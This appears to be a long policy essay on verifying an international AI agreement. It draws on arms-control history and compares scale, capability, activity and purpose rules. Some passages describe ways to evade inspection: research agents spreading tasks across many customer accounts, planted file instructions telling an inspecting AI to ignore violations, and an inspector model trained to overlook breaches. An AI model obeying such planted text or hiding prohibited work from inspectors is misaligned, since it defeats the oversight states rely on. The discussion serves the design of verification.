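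### When rockets stopped looking alike

Early space rockets were missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a version of its first intercontinental missile, the R-7. In 1962 an adapted Atlas missile launched John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth.

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles that would have been hard to verify. American intelligence analysts had written in 1962 that they could identify the main facilities of the Soviet space program, but they also found that the program shared its rockets and launch sites with the military. A new rocket on a launch pad might therefore be for either. To check a freeze, the Americans wanted extensive inspections of both missile sites and space launch sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the proposal failed.

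Over the next few years, engineers gave the two kinds of rocket different designs. The armed forces moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack. Space programs built larger rockets to lift heavier loads, kept using liquid fuel and launched from well-known sites above ground. In 1971 American analysts could easily distinguish Soviet missiles from Soviet space launchers. In 1972, eight years after the failed freeze, the two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missile launchers. They checked it mainly by satellite, without inspectors on the ground.

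Other things had changed too. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. By 1972 the two countries were roughly equal, and satellites had improved. But better photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 1962 American analysts could already find the Soviet space sites and still couldn't separate the space program from the missile force.

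Some arms control treaties required countries to make systems with different purposes easier to tell apart. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles separately from other bombers. The United States added a small curved fairing at the wing roots of the B-52s that carried these missiles, so that Soviet satellites could recognize them. For some aircraft, the treaty required a visible difference that, unlike a marking, showed whether the plane could perform the mission. START, signed in 1991, prohibited space launch facilities from overlapping with bases for intercontinental missiles.

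### Inference from mismatch

In the first three cases, nobody saw the equipment being used for its prohibited purpose. The Soviet radar never operated, Iraq had stopped producing toxin before UNSCOM arrived, and the building at Parchin was empty. Inspectors and analysts inferred that a declared purpose was false because it didn't match the quantities, the design or the records. Applying the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological treaties can involve similar reasoning, since it means judging whether quantities fit a permitted purpose.

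A mismatch between stated purpose and evidence is most convincing when outsiders know what honest use looks like. UNSCOM could call 39 tonnes of growth media absurd because it knew how hospitals use the material and how much they need. Without that knowledge, the inspectors would have had a much weaker case. Similarly, American analysts knew which way a radar for tracking satellites should point.

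Inspectors can disprove one purpose without proving another. Iraq's growth media had not gone to hospitals, but UNSCOM didn't have a full account of the country's biological weapons until a general left Iraq. Katayev's note gives a less alarming explanation of the Soviet radar than the one American officials feared. At Parchin, the IAEA rejected Iran's explanation but couldn't establish a firm alternative.

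Iraq also provides the best evidence against trusting a mismatch too much. UN inspectors spent years trying to balance its biological accounts, and in 1998 an international team of experts still couldn't verify them. According to the Commonwealth Institute, the items still unresolved just before the 2003 invasion included about 2,160 kg of growth media. Many governments took the gaps as signs of hidden weapons, but American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and could not document the destruction.

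In 2002 the CIA argued that Iraq was trying to buy aluminum tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, partly because it thought the specifications were too exact for ordinary rockets. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. IAEA inspectors interviewed Iraqi engineers, went through their records and found that the engineers had tightened the specifications while trying to make an unreliable rocket work. The CIA had inferred the wrong purpose from the tubes' design, partly because it misjudged how exact a real rocket program's specifications might be.

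These are also only the cases that came to light. It took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons program. Nobody knows how many other false declarations have gone undetected because the quantities matched.

All of these disputes took longer to judge than a 90-day training run would last, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop one. The quickest verdict, the American one on the Soviet radar, took about six months. It was that quick because the treaty specified where such a radar could be and which way it had to face, so satellite photographs provided most of the evidence the Americans needed.

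### Looking for mismatches in a data center

Inspectors of AI training could look for similar evidence, although most of it would be weaker:

| Evidence in the weapons cases | Possible counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More growth media than hospitals could use | More computation than customers could use | A new company's demand may triple in a year |
| Foreign suppliers' sales records | Records from chip makers, cloud providers and firms that sell training tasks | A company can write its own code and tasks |
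| Air filters that a feed plant didn't need | Faster links between chips than customer service needs | Large models may need fast links to serve customers |
| False paperwork for a fermenter | Logs that don't match a company's declaration | A vague declaration is hard to contradict |
| A radar far inland that faced inward | Research at a site declared for customer service | Work can move between sites |

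Suppliers' records might be the most useful of the first four. Iraq could recreate its own delivery documents but couldn't alter a British company's sales records. A business that had sold an AI developer thousands of training tasks in machine-learning research would have invoices, and perhaps letters explaining what the developer wanted. Inspectors could not use such records to catch a developer that kept all this work in-house.

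The radar example suggests that states could agree on where research may take place, instead of relying on inspectors to recognize it wherever it occurs.

### Separate sites for research and customers

Suppose the coding company divides its 100,000 chips between two declared sites. At the customer site, 80,000 chips run finished models for people outside the company. The other 20,000 are at the research site, where the company does all its training and experiments and runs the AI agents that help its own staff. A treaty would prohibit research at the customer site.

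Inspectors at the larger site would then not have to decide whether an experiment was meant to improve a coding assistant or to automate the laboratory, because any experiment there would break the rule. They could monitor the other 20,000 chips most closely and ask who was directing the agents. The company might also accept intrusive inspectors more readily at one site than at both.

Separation wouldn't reveal what a pretraining run was for, because both example companies would pretrain their models at their research sites. It would also make pretraining slower. With a fifth as many chips running at the same speed, a 90-day run would take 450 days. A company that wanted to finish sooner would have to declare more chips for research, and other states would at least learn something about its plans from that.

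The arrangement would also leave many chips idle. Customers' demand rises and falls, and companies can normally use spare chips for their own research when demand is low. If the 80,000 chips were busy 60% of the time on average, the company would lose the equivalent of 32,000 chips for research, which is more than it has at the research site. Space engineers and missile engineers wanted different rockets anyway, so the rockets stayed different without a treaty. AI companies have some reasons to separate their sites, since customers get faster answers from a nearby data center and a large training run works best in one place. But they would have to give up a lot of useful computing time to follow the rule, so they would be tempted to break it.

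### How easily the work can move

The main objection to separating sites is that computing work moves far more easily than factory work. Iraq moved a line of fermenters to Al Hakam in October 1988 and began producing toxin there the following April. Converting a factory in place could be quicker, but it still took Iraq about three months. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq took over a plant that made foot-and-mouth vaccine, and by November the plant was producing botulinum toxin.

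A company can move an AI model in minutes. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits, which a connection of 100 billion bits a second could transfer in 80 seconds. The company could start running research agents at the customer site that night and go back to serving customers there in the morning. UNSCOM tagged more than 1,300 pieces of Iraqi equipment to keep track of them. Inspectors could tag AI chips too, but the tags wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

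Site separation would therefore require controlling what goes in and out. A model with a trillion weights is a large file, and a customer site should need a new one only occasionally. Devices on the network cables, like those Cankaya proposes, could detect a large transfer, and inspectors could approve each model before the site used it. This would make it harder to bring in a secret research model.

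It would do less to stop the company from using the approved one. Suppose agents at the research site break their work into programming tasks and send them to the customer site through ordinary accounts. The requests would be text, like any other customer's, and many would look like normal software work. Inspectors might notice one customer sending an enormous number of requests, but the company could spread them over hundreds of accounts. The site could refuse all requests about machine learning, but that would turn away many honest customers.

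The experiments would be harder to disguise, because AI agents usually have to train a model to find out whether a new idea works. An alarm like Kimpson's might detect the training, though nobody has shown that it works across a whole data center. If it did, research agents could use the customer site's chips to plan and write code, but would have to run most of their experiments at the research site, where inspectors could count them.

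This would be a visible difference but a limited one, because it depends on research needing experiments too large to run elsewhere. Barnett found that many innovations needed only a handful of chips, which suggests that much of the early work could be done in an ordinary office, outside both declared sites.

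## Inspection, secrecy and false alarms

Dividing research and customer service between two sites would help only if foreign inspectors could enter both. A government may lose secrets by letting them in or look guilty by refusing. Inspectors also make mistakes, and if states have threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, a mistake could lead to an attack on an innocent company.

### Transparency and security

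Arms races are expensive for everyone in them, yet rivals seldom agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who can look for prohibited weapons can also see where the country is weak. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors.

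Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. For a deal to hold, cheating must not pay. Leaving out some details, this requires:

chance of exposure × what the cheat would lose ≥ expected gain from cheating

Inspectors may expose a cheat by catching the work in progress. Otherwise the state may finish the weapon, and in the model everyone then finds out. If s is the chance of finishing in a given period and d is the chance that inspectors detect unfinished work:

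chance of exposure = s + d × (1 − s)

In an invented case, a cheat would lose 100 units of benefit if exposed, expects to gain 60 by cheating, and has a 10% chance of finishing. Deterring the cheat requires at least a 60% chance of exposure. If finishing also exposes the cheat, inspectors must detect unfinished work at least 56% of the time.

The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. If access reveals too much, the monitoring state may gain more by using the information to attack, or to build its own weapons, than by keeping the agreement. If this happens once access gives inspectors a 70% chance of detecting cheating, the two states can agree on any level of access that keeps the chance between 56% and 70%. If it happens at 40%, no level of access suits both. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat.

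Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq also planned to resume its weapons programs once sanctions ended, which may have been another reason for the obstruction.

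The trade-off can ease, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree to inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Both had come to see the access as less dangerous. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that political upheaval at home can make rivals more willing to try such agreements, and that states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

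The trade-off is worst in cases like Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material is slow and requires large reactors or enrichment plants, of which there are few. Turning it into a bomb is quick, and a state could do it at any of many military bases and pass it off as work on ordinary explosives. In AI, a limit on scale resembles the ban on producing material, since large training runs need large buildings, while rules about purpose or activity are closer to the ban on making bombs.

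### What inspectors would see under each rule

A rough ranking of the four rules, from least to most intrusive, looks like this:

| Rule | What inspectors need to see | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Chip counts, hours of use, samples of the work | How much computing power the state has and how quickly it could redirect it |
| Capability | The finished model and the best software for running it | The model's other strengths, and how to get more out of it |
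| Activity | Logs of AI agents' work, and who approved it | Research ideas, failed experiments, the design of the next model |
| Purpose | Plans, budgets, training rewards, staff messages | Business strategy, future products, work for the government |

A purpose-based rule comes last because so much of the evidence is in what people write to each other. Even the honest coding company would have to show its plans and messages to a rival government's inspectors, who couldn't otherwise tell it from the research company.

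The order can change with how compliance is checked. In the least intrusive checks for a scale-based rule, chips could report their location by timing signals to servers around the world. According to Scher and Thiergart, this might reveal only a chip's general area and would require no visit, though someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The strictest checks would require inspectors to rerun much of a company's work using its code and data.

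A capability test might be less intrusive than a strict scale-based rule. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that other software can't read. The environment would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to keep out a determined state.

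### Better monitoring and better spying

Even a light scale-based rule could expose secrets. In the essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow each one. He thinks monitors might learn how quickly a state could mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

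If the coding company reported its total computation every day, its 90 figures would show when the run started, stopped for repairs and finished. A rival that combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases might work out when the next model was due. The rival could also store the figures and analyze them again in five years with better AI.

Daley worries most that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI may speed this up, because it can extract both more evidence of cheating and more secrets from the same data.

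No instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

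He calls his main technical remedy "filterability." A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore the rest. In the coding company's case, a device might keep the 90 daily figures on site and report only whether the total stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

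Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. It also could not stop an intelligence agency from combining the answer with information from elsewhere. His feedback loop is an untested argument, since no AI agreement exists. Coe and Vaynman's cases support its first step, that fear of spying makes states refuse access. It is less clear that better technology would make agreement harder overall, because engineers could also use it to produce narrower reports.

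### An AI that reports only a verdict

A human inspector may remember what she read in a company's files, but an AI inspector could be erased after every visit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore suggest having an AI examine a project's code and commands on site and release only a short report or a verdict. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible." A few weeks earlier, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, had argued that a capable model could act as a trusted go-between if it kept no memory and had strict limits on its inputs and outputs.

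Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a prototype that he built at ARIA, a British government research agency. Adapted to an AI company, an inspection would go like this:

1. The company computes a hash of every file it submits, so that it can't quietly change one later.
2. It starts the inspecting AI in a trusted execution environment. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running there.
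3. The foreign inspectors check the statement and send a question with a yes-or-no answer.
4. The AI lists, searches and reads the company's files until it can answer.
5. A filter releases only one of four words: true, false, unsure or error.
6. The AI and the company sign a record of what happened. Only the company can decrypt the AI's full reasoning.

A choice among four words carries at most 2 bits of information. Rowstron would allow about 40 questions in a session:

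40 questions × 2 bits = 80 bits

That is far too little to copy a model's weights, or even to extract a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions could carry 320 bits, so a treaty would have to limit the total across inspections. It would also have to limit the subject of the questions, because forty honest answers about whether a rival's new training method works could be very valuable.

Rowstron tested the prototype on the code from 21 published computer science papers. When he asked whether the code implemented the paper and had produced the paper's results, the system mostly answered yes, and its few "no" answers looked correct when he checked them. When he paired the code with the wrong paper, the system answered no every time.

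It was less consistent on three questions that he considered more subjective, such as whether an average programmer would call the code production quality. On these, 18 of the 63 answers changed between rounds, even though the code was the same. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. An inspector asked to judge whether a project is "destabilizing" could expect many borderline cases too.

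The prototype also falls well short of what a treaty would need. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary security features, so he only simulated the sealed environment. Google's Gemini read the files, but it ran elsewhere, so parts of the private files had to leave the building. A smaller model could run inside the sealed environment, but it would be worse at inspecting the files.

A dishonest company could also plant instructions in its files telling the AI to ignore violations. Rowstron has no reliable way to prevent this, and relies on the signed record to prove afterwards that it happened. That might be enough for two businesses that can sue each other, but it would be less help to a state that had wrongly cleared a rival's project months earlier.

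Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, studied what a language model might give away when it answers questions about private documents, compares private lists or searches a private database. They found that a sealed environment isn't enough, because the model can repeat what it has read. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers, which made leaks negligible in their tests. But they excluded attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behavior, and everyone still had to trust the chip's manufacturer. China might not trust an American chip to guard its secrets, and the United States would probably feel the same about a Chinese one.

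Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip, but it is slow. Duddu and He report that existing methods for running a language model on encrypted data take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than two days. An inspecting AI might read millions of tokens of code before reaching a verdict.

### What to ask the inspecting AI

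Under a scale-based rule, the AI could receive an exact instruction, such as "add up the operations in each run and answer true if any total exceeds 10^26." It would still have to check that the records had not been falsified, but two competent inspectors with the same records should reach the same answer. A capability-based rule also allows an exact instruction once the states have agreed on the tests, the tools and the pass mark.

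Under an activity-based rule, the AI could search the logs for experiments that no person had approved, once the states had told it how much human review counts as direction. Under a purpose-based rule, it would have to decide whether the company was training the model in order to automate AI research, which might mean weighing a sales forecast against an engineer's messages.

The hardest instruction for an inspecting AI would be to check whether a project is "destabilizing", even with a more precise definition of the word. The answer depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals the project would put its owner, and inspecting the building wouldn't show how far the rivals have got. To answer properly, the AI would need secret information from both countries.

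A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Such proofs already exist for audits that programmers can write as an ordinary computation. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every check that needs an outside judgment or measurement, even if the person checking has plenty of time.

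One of their examples is a company that wants to prove a new drug is safe without revealing the molecule. A buyer who wants a laboratory to confirm this has to submit the secret molecule. Chiesa and colleagues found a way around the problem if the laboratory signs its results, because the company can then use the signature in its proof. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and the buyer has to trust it to sign only genuine results.

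The theorem rules out a method that works for every such check, but particular checks may still be possible. For AI training, it suggests treating a computation limit quite differently from a ban on "destabilizing" projects. Once inspectors have reliable records, adding up operations is an ordinary computation, but deciding whether a project is destabilizing requires a judge whom both states trust with their secrets.

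The states could try to turn the judgment into a computation by agreeing on one fixed AI model and one fixed instruction. A proof could then establish that the model returned "false" when asked whether the project was destabilizing, but not that this answer was correct. Both governments would have to accept the model's answers as the working definition of "destabilizing" before they knew what those answers would be.

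### Vetting the inspector and appealing its verdict

In Rowstron's design, both sides can read the inspecting program, and the chip's signed statement confirms that this is the program running. This protects ordinary software well against tampering. A language model is harder to vet because its behavior depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like code, and its developer might have trained it to overlook certain violations. Scher and Thiergart think an AI that both sides trusted would be very useful for verification, but that getting one depends on favorable technical developments.

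Each government could instead bring its own model and have both examine the same files. If each model were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

People would have to settle those cases, and a one-word verdict gives them little information. In Rowstron's prototype, the company can decrypt the AI's reasoning and show it to a court. A wrongly accused company has a good reason to do this, though it would give up some secrets, but a wrongly cleared one would keep quiet, so the other side might never learn of the mistake.

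A treaty could give a small joint panel access to only the disputed files. Daley proposes a similar panel, but for testing the monitoring methods rather than hearing appeals. The appeals panel would also need a deadline, since a 90-day training run might finish before the panel reached a decision.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates verification from enforcement, as nuclear arms control does. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. If one of them were accused, the other would probably have to respond on its own.

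### How many alarms would be false

Under MAIM, a state might respond to an alarm with sabotage, so it matters how often alarms are correct. Suppose two rivals have declared 40 training runs, of which 2 are prohibited. Inspectors have a test that correctly identifies both prohibited and permitted runs 90% of the time.

true alarms: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alarms: 38 × 0.1 = 3.8

On average there would be 5.6 alarms, about two-thirds of them false. As with suspicious traces, the false share is high mainly because prohibited runs are rare. The chance of no false alarms across all 38 permitted runs is only about 2%.

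The same test is much more reliable for clearing companies than for accusing them. On average 34.4 runs would pass, and less than 1% of those (0.2 runs) would be prohibited. Inspectors could also apply a second test to the runs that failed the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would leave 1.62 true alarms and 0.38 false ones, so about 81% of the remaining alarms would be right. A second test based on the same evidence would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

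The 90% figure is invented, and the real one would depend on the rule. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could be wrong by a factor of two and still correctly clear a run of 10^25 FLOP, so measurement errors would matter only near the limit. A purpose-based rule has no such margin, because training a genuine coding assistant can look almost exactly like training an automated researcher.

A frightened government might act even on an alarm that is probably false. In this example, a run that sets off an alarm has a 32% chance of being prohibited. If the government thinks missing a prohibited run would be three times as bad as sabotaging a permitted one, that chance is high enough to justify sabotage. If it thinks missing one would be 20 times as bad, any chance above 1 in 21, or 4.8%, is enough. Since 5% of the declared runs are prohibited to begin with, by this logic it should sabotage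 all 40 without inspecting any of them.

This leaves out retaliation, which is a strong reason for restraint, but it shows that even a poor test could protect most innocent companies. A government that believed the results would spare the roughly 34 runs that passed, leaving only about four innocent runs at risk.

False alarms also make an agreement harder to reach in the first place. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen. If the test can raise false alarms, a state that complies would also risk punishment, so the agreement would be worth less to it.

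### Whether rivals can see enough

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is the critical weakness of MAIM. He imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. He also describes the opposite error, in which American spies miss a powerful new design for AI models and China reaches superintelligence first.

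Arnold thinks both errors are likely because states would rely too much on chips, computation and data centers, which are incomplete guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to understand. Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could raise tensions. A government that couldn't tell how close its rival was to a breakthrough might strike first, and the rival would know this.

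Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already have good reason to spy on foreign laboratories, and military hackers have good reason to prepare attacks on them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the talks and inspections they propose to make mistakes less likely. They also doubt that states will adopt verification without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one.

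They are right that the US government would know no more about Chinese laboratories if everyone abandoned MAIM. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the danger better, which could make those governments quicker to act on a doubtful alarm. Much depends on whether states adopt the inspections along with the threats. Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that states often won't, because the threat of sabotage gives them even more reason to hide where their data centers are vulnerable.

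In the dispute over red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity can deter, but this answers only part of Arnold's objection. A government planning an intelligence recursion may hold back because it doesn't know how its rival would respond, but the rival still has to find out whether the recursion is happening. Ambiguity could even add to the false alarms, since an innocent company can't stay well clear of a line without knowing where it is.

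States could limit the damage from false alarms by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities. A government that thought a violation 32% likely could request another inspection or increase its spying, which would do little harm if it was wrong.

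Covert sabotage is riskier than it looks. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this gives an attacker cover, because the victim may blame a bug. But if the coding company's run failed because of faulty chips, its government might suspect sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

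## What each kind of rule catches and misses

Even perfect inspectors would miss some violations, because the rule they enforce doesn't cover them. For instance, an exact chip count won't reveal a dangerous model that needed few chips to train. Six invented test cases show where the four kinds of rule differ.

Suppose a treaty adopts one of the four kinds of rule, and any scale limit is set at 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors can count declared chips, test the models they are given and read the logs at declared sites. To judge purpose, they rely on the company's documents and what its staff tell them.

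In the table, "wrongly caught" means the rule stops a project that would not have given anyone an automated researcher, and "allowed" means the rule permits such a project.

| Test case | Purpose | Capability | Scale | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, used a year later to automate research | Missed | Caught after training | Caught on day 29 | Caught when the research starts |
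| Small run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that gains strong research ability from a larger model | Missed unless documents surface | Caught if anyone tests it | Missed | Caught if anyone watches its use |
| Scientific model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with narrow abilities | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly caught | Allowed |
| Openly declared research-automation project of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that fails | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly caught if agents worked unsupervised |
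| State project of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP labelled commercial | Probably missed | Missed if the state submits a weaker model | Caught | Missed if the state hides the logs |
| Run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP whose purpose changes on day 45 | Missed unless the change comes to light | Caught after training | Missed | Caught when the research starts |

### When the plan changes

The commercial run is the coding run from the earlier examples. The company trains its model, sells it for a year, and then uses thousands of copies of it to develop a successor. A purpose-based rule misses the original training run because nobody had a prohibited purpose at the time.

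A limit on scale would have stopped the run on day 29, long before anyone thought of automating research. But it would also have stopped every other run of that size. If one in 20 such companies later automates its research, the limit stops 19 harmless projects for every dangerous one. People who fear that automated research could end in human extinction will accept that trade-off more readily than people who mainly want to slow a rival.

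The run whose purpose changes midway is small enough to stay within the limit. On day 45, a new owner decides to use the model to automate research. A purpose-based rule could cover this by requiring a new declaration, as the American export rule of November does when a data center changes its work. But the chips would do the same work before and after the decision, so monitoring them would not reveal a breach.

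Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to the half-trained model, which was legal when the company saved it. A company allowed to keep the model could sell it to another firm that has not yet decided what to do with it.

### A small model with a large teacher

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a common and cheap technique known as distillation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models," which he called a polite word for stealing, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His accusation, made in a trade dispute, is weak evidence about any particular model.

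The Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in January 2025. It used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 training samples, then trained smaller models from other companies on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, there were 4 billion tokens in all:

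6 × (32 × 10^9 weights) × (4 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That figure covers one pass through the examples, but even several passes would be below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty begins monitoring new runs. The small model's original pretraining took far more computation, but another company had already done it and published the weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, the teacher model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a limit of 10^26 would have allowed that too.

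Research ability may be harder to pass on than mathematical ability, because mathematics problems have answers that are easy to check. The small run in the table is based on the assumption that 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to pass on research ability. That is roughly the training compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

A treaty could count the computation that went into the teacher's answers. The EU's AI Act already does this, since its preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's training total. But it would hardly have mattered here. Using a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for every token, and R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time:

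2 × (37 × 10^9 weights) × (4 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

Counting the teacher's training would make a real difference, but it is hard to know where to stop counting. AI models now write a good deal of the text on the internet, so a company that trained on ordinary web pages might have to add a share of the computation used to train every model that wrote some of them.

A capability test would catch the small model if inspectors ran the test on it. To do that, they would have to test models of every size or have some reason to pick this one.

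### Narrow science and honest failure

The scientific model learns from protein sequences and weather records and can't automate AI research, but a limit of 10^26 FLOP would still block its training. This is probably the easiest mistake in the table to correct, because inspectors can look at the data. Testers can miss an ability in a chatbot if they use the wrong software, but there is much less to miss in a model that was trained without any computer code and produces only proteins or temperatures.

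The EU avoids catching narrow models by applying its 10^25 FLOP threshold only to general-purpose ones. The European Commission's guidance of July 2025 gives weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow for a model to count as general-purpose. A weather model would be harder to classify if its developer also trained it on textbooks and programming manuals so that scientists could question it in English.

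A project that fails is harder to judge. A company might openly aim to automate AI research but train a model that turns out to be bad at it. A purpose-based rule would have stopped the company on the first day. In hindsight that would have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known this at the time, and the next such project might succeed.

Stopping the project also gives other companies a reason to hide such aims, for example by declaring that they are training a coding assistant. A capability-based rule would not stop a company that had failed to achieve its aim, so the company could tell inspectors what it was trying to do. Inspectors would still need to track the failed model, since better post-training might give it the capability.

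Under an activity-based rule, whether a failed project was illegal depends on who directed it. A company whose staff directed every step did nothing illegal, but one that left its agents to design a successor for a month broke the rule, even if they made no progress. Prohibiting experiments like that of Kirgis and colleagues would remove some of the best evidence of how close automated research is, so negotiators might want to exempt small experiments.

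### A government behind the label

In the state project, a defense ministry secretly pays a commercial firm to build an automated researcher, which the firm declares as a coding assistant. An ordinary company that lies about its purpose has to worry that its own government will find out, but here the government is helping with the lie. It can supply real customers, tell the staff what to say and punish anyone who talks.

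A firm can also give inspectors a weaker model to test. The sealed test environment that Scher and Thiergart propose could confirm that the model's code and weights match those the firm trained or uses. This would expose a substitute for a model that inspectors already know about. But if the firm sells one model to the public and keeps another for the ministry, the public model could pass the check.

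A limit on scale works best in this case. The ministry's label doesn't affect the count, so to evade the limit the ministry would have to hide chips or falsify the record of their work. Either is harder than faking a business plan, though a state has more means of doing it than a company.

### Combining the rules

Scale and capability fail on different cases. The scale limit misses the small run and the run that changes purpose, both of which a capability test could catch. It also catches the state project, which might pass a capability test by submitting a weaker model. Neither has to determine what anyone intended. An agreement could therefore use both, with purpose in a smaller role:

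1. A developer must declare any run expected to exceed, say, 10^25 FLOP and open it to inspection.
2. Inspectors test the model during and after training. It is illegal if it can automate AI research.
3. A developer with a narrow, permitted purpose may ask for lighter inspection, but has to show that the model suits that purpose and little else.

The threshold can be low because crossing it is not a violation. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so the inspectors' workload would be large but not unreasonable.

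The exemption should cover only the inspections. If a good enough purpose could also excuse a model from the capability limit, the ministry in the example would invent such a purpose. Keeping the limit would not hurt the scientific developer, whose model is far below it.

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing design. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities," and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the duties apply, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

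The developer has to argue from the model's characteristics, so a promise to use the model only for selling software would not be enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. A similar power would let treaty inspectors apply the rules to the small distilled model, if they knew it existed.

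The EU can work this way partly because a developer that disagrees can go to court. The United States and China would have no such court, and each would be asking the other to accept that its own companies' models were harmless.

The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for general models. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about 10^24 operations, which was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

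The order also covered data centers with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, the same as each example building. It therefore set one threshold for data centers and two for models, depending on what was in the training data.

An agreement on automated research could likewise set a lower threshold for training mainly on AI research tasks. But these tasks would be harder to recognize than DNA sequences, because a machine learning task may be ordinary work for a coding assistant. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by adding enough other text to keep research tasks to 40% of the training data.

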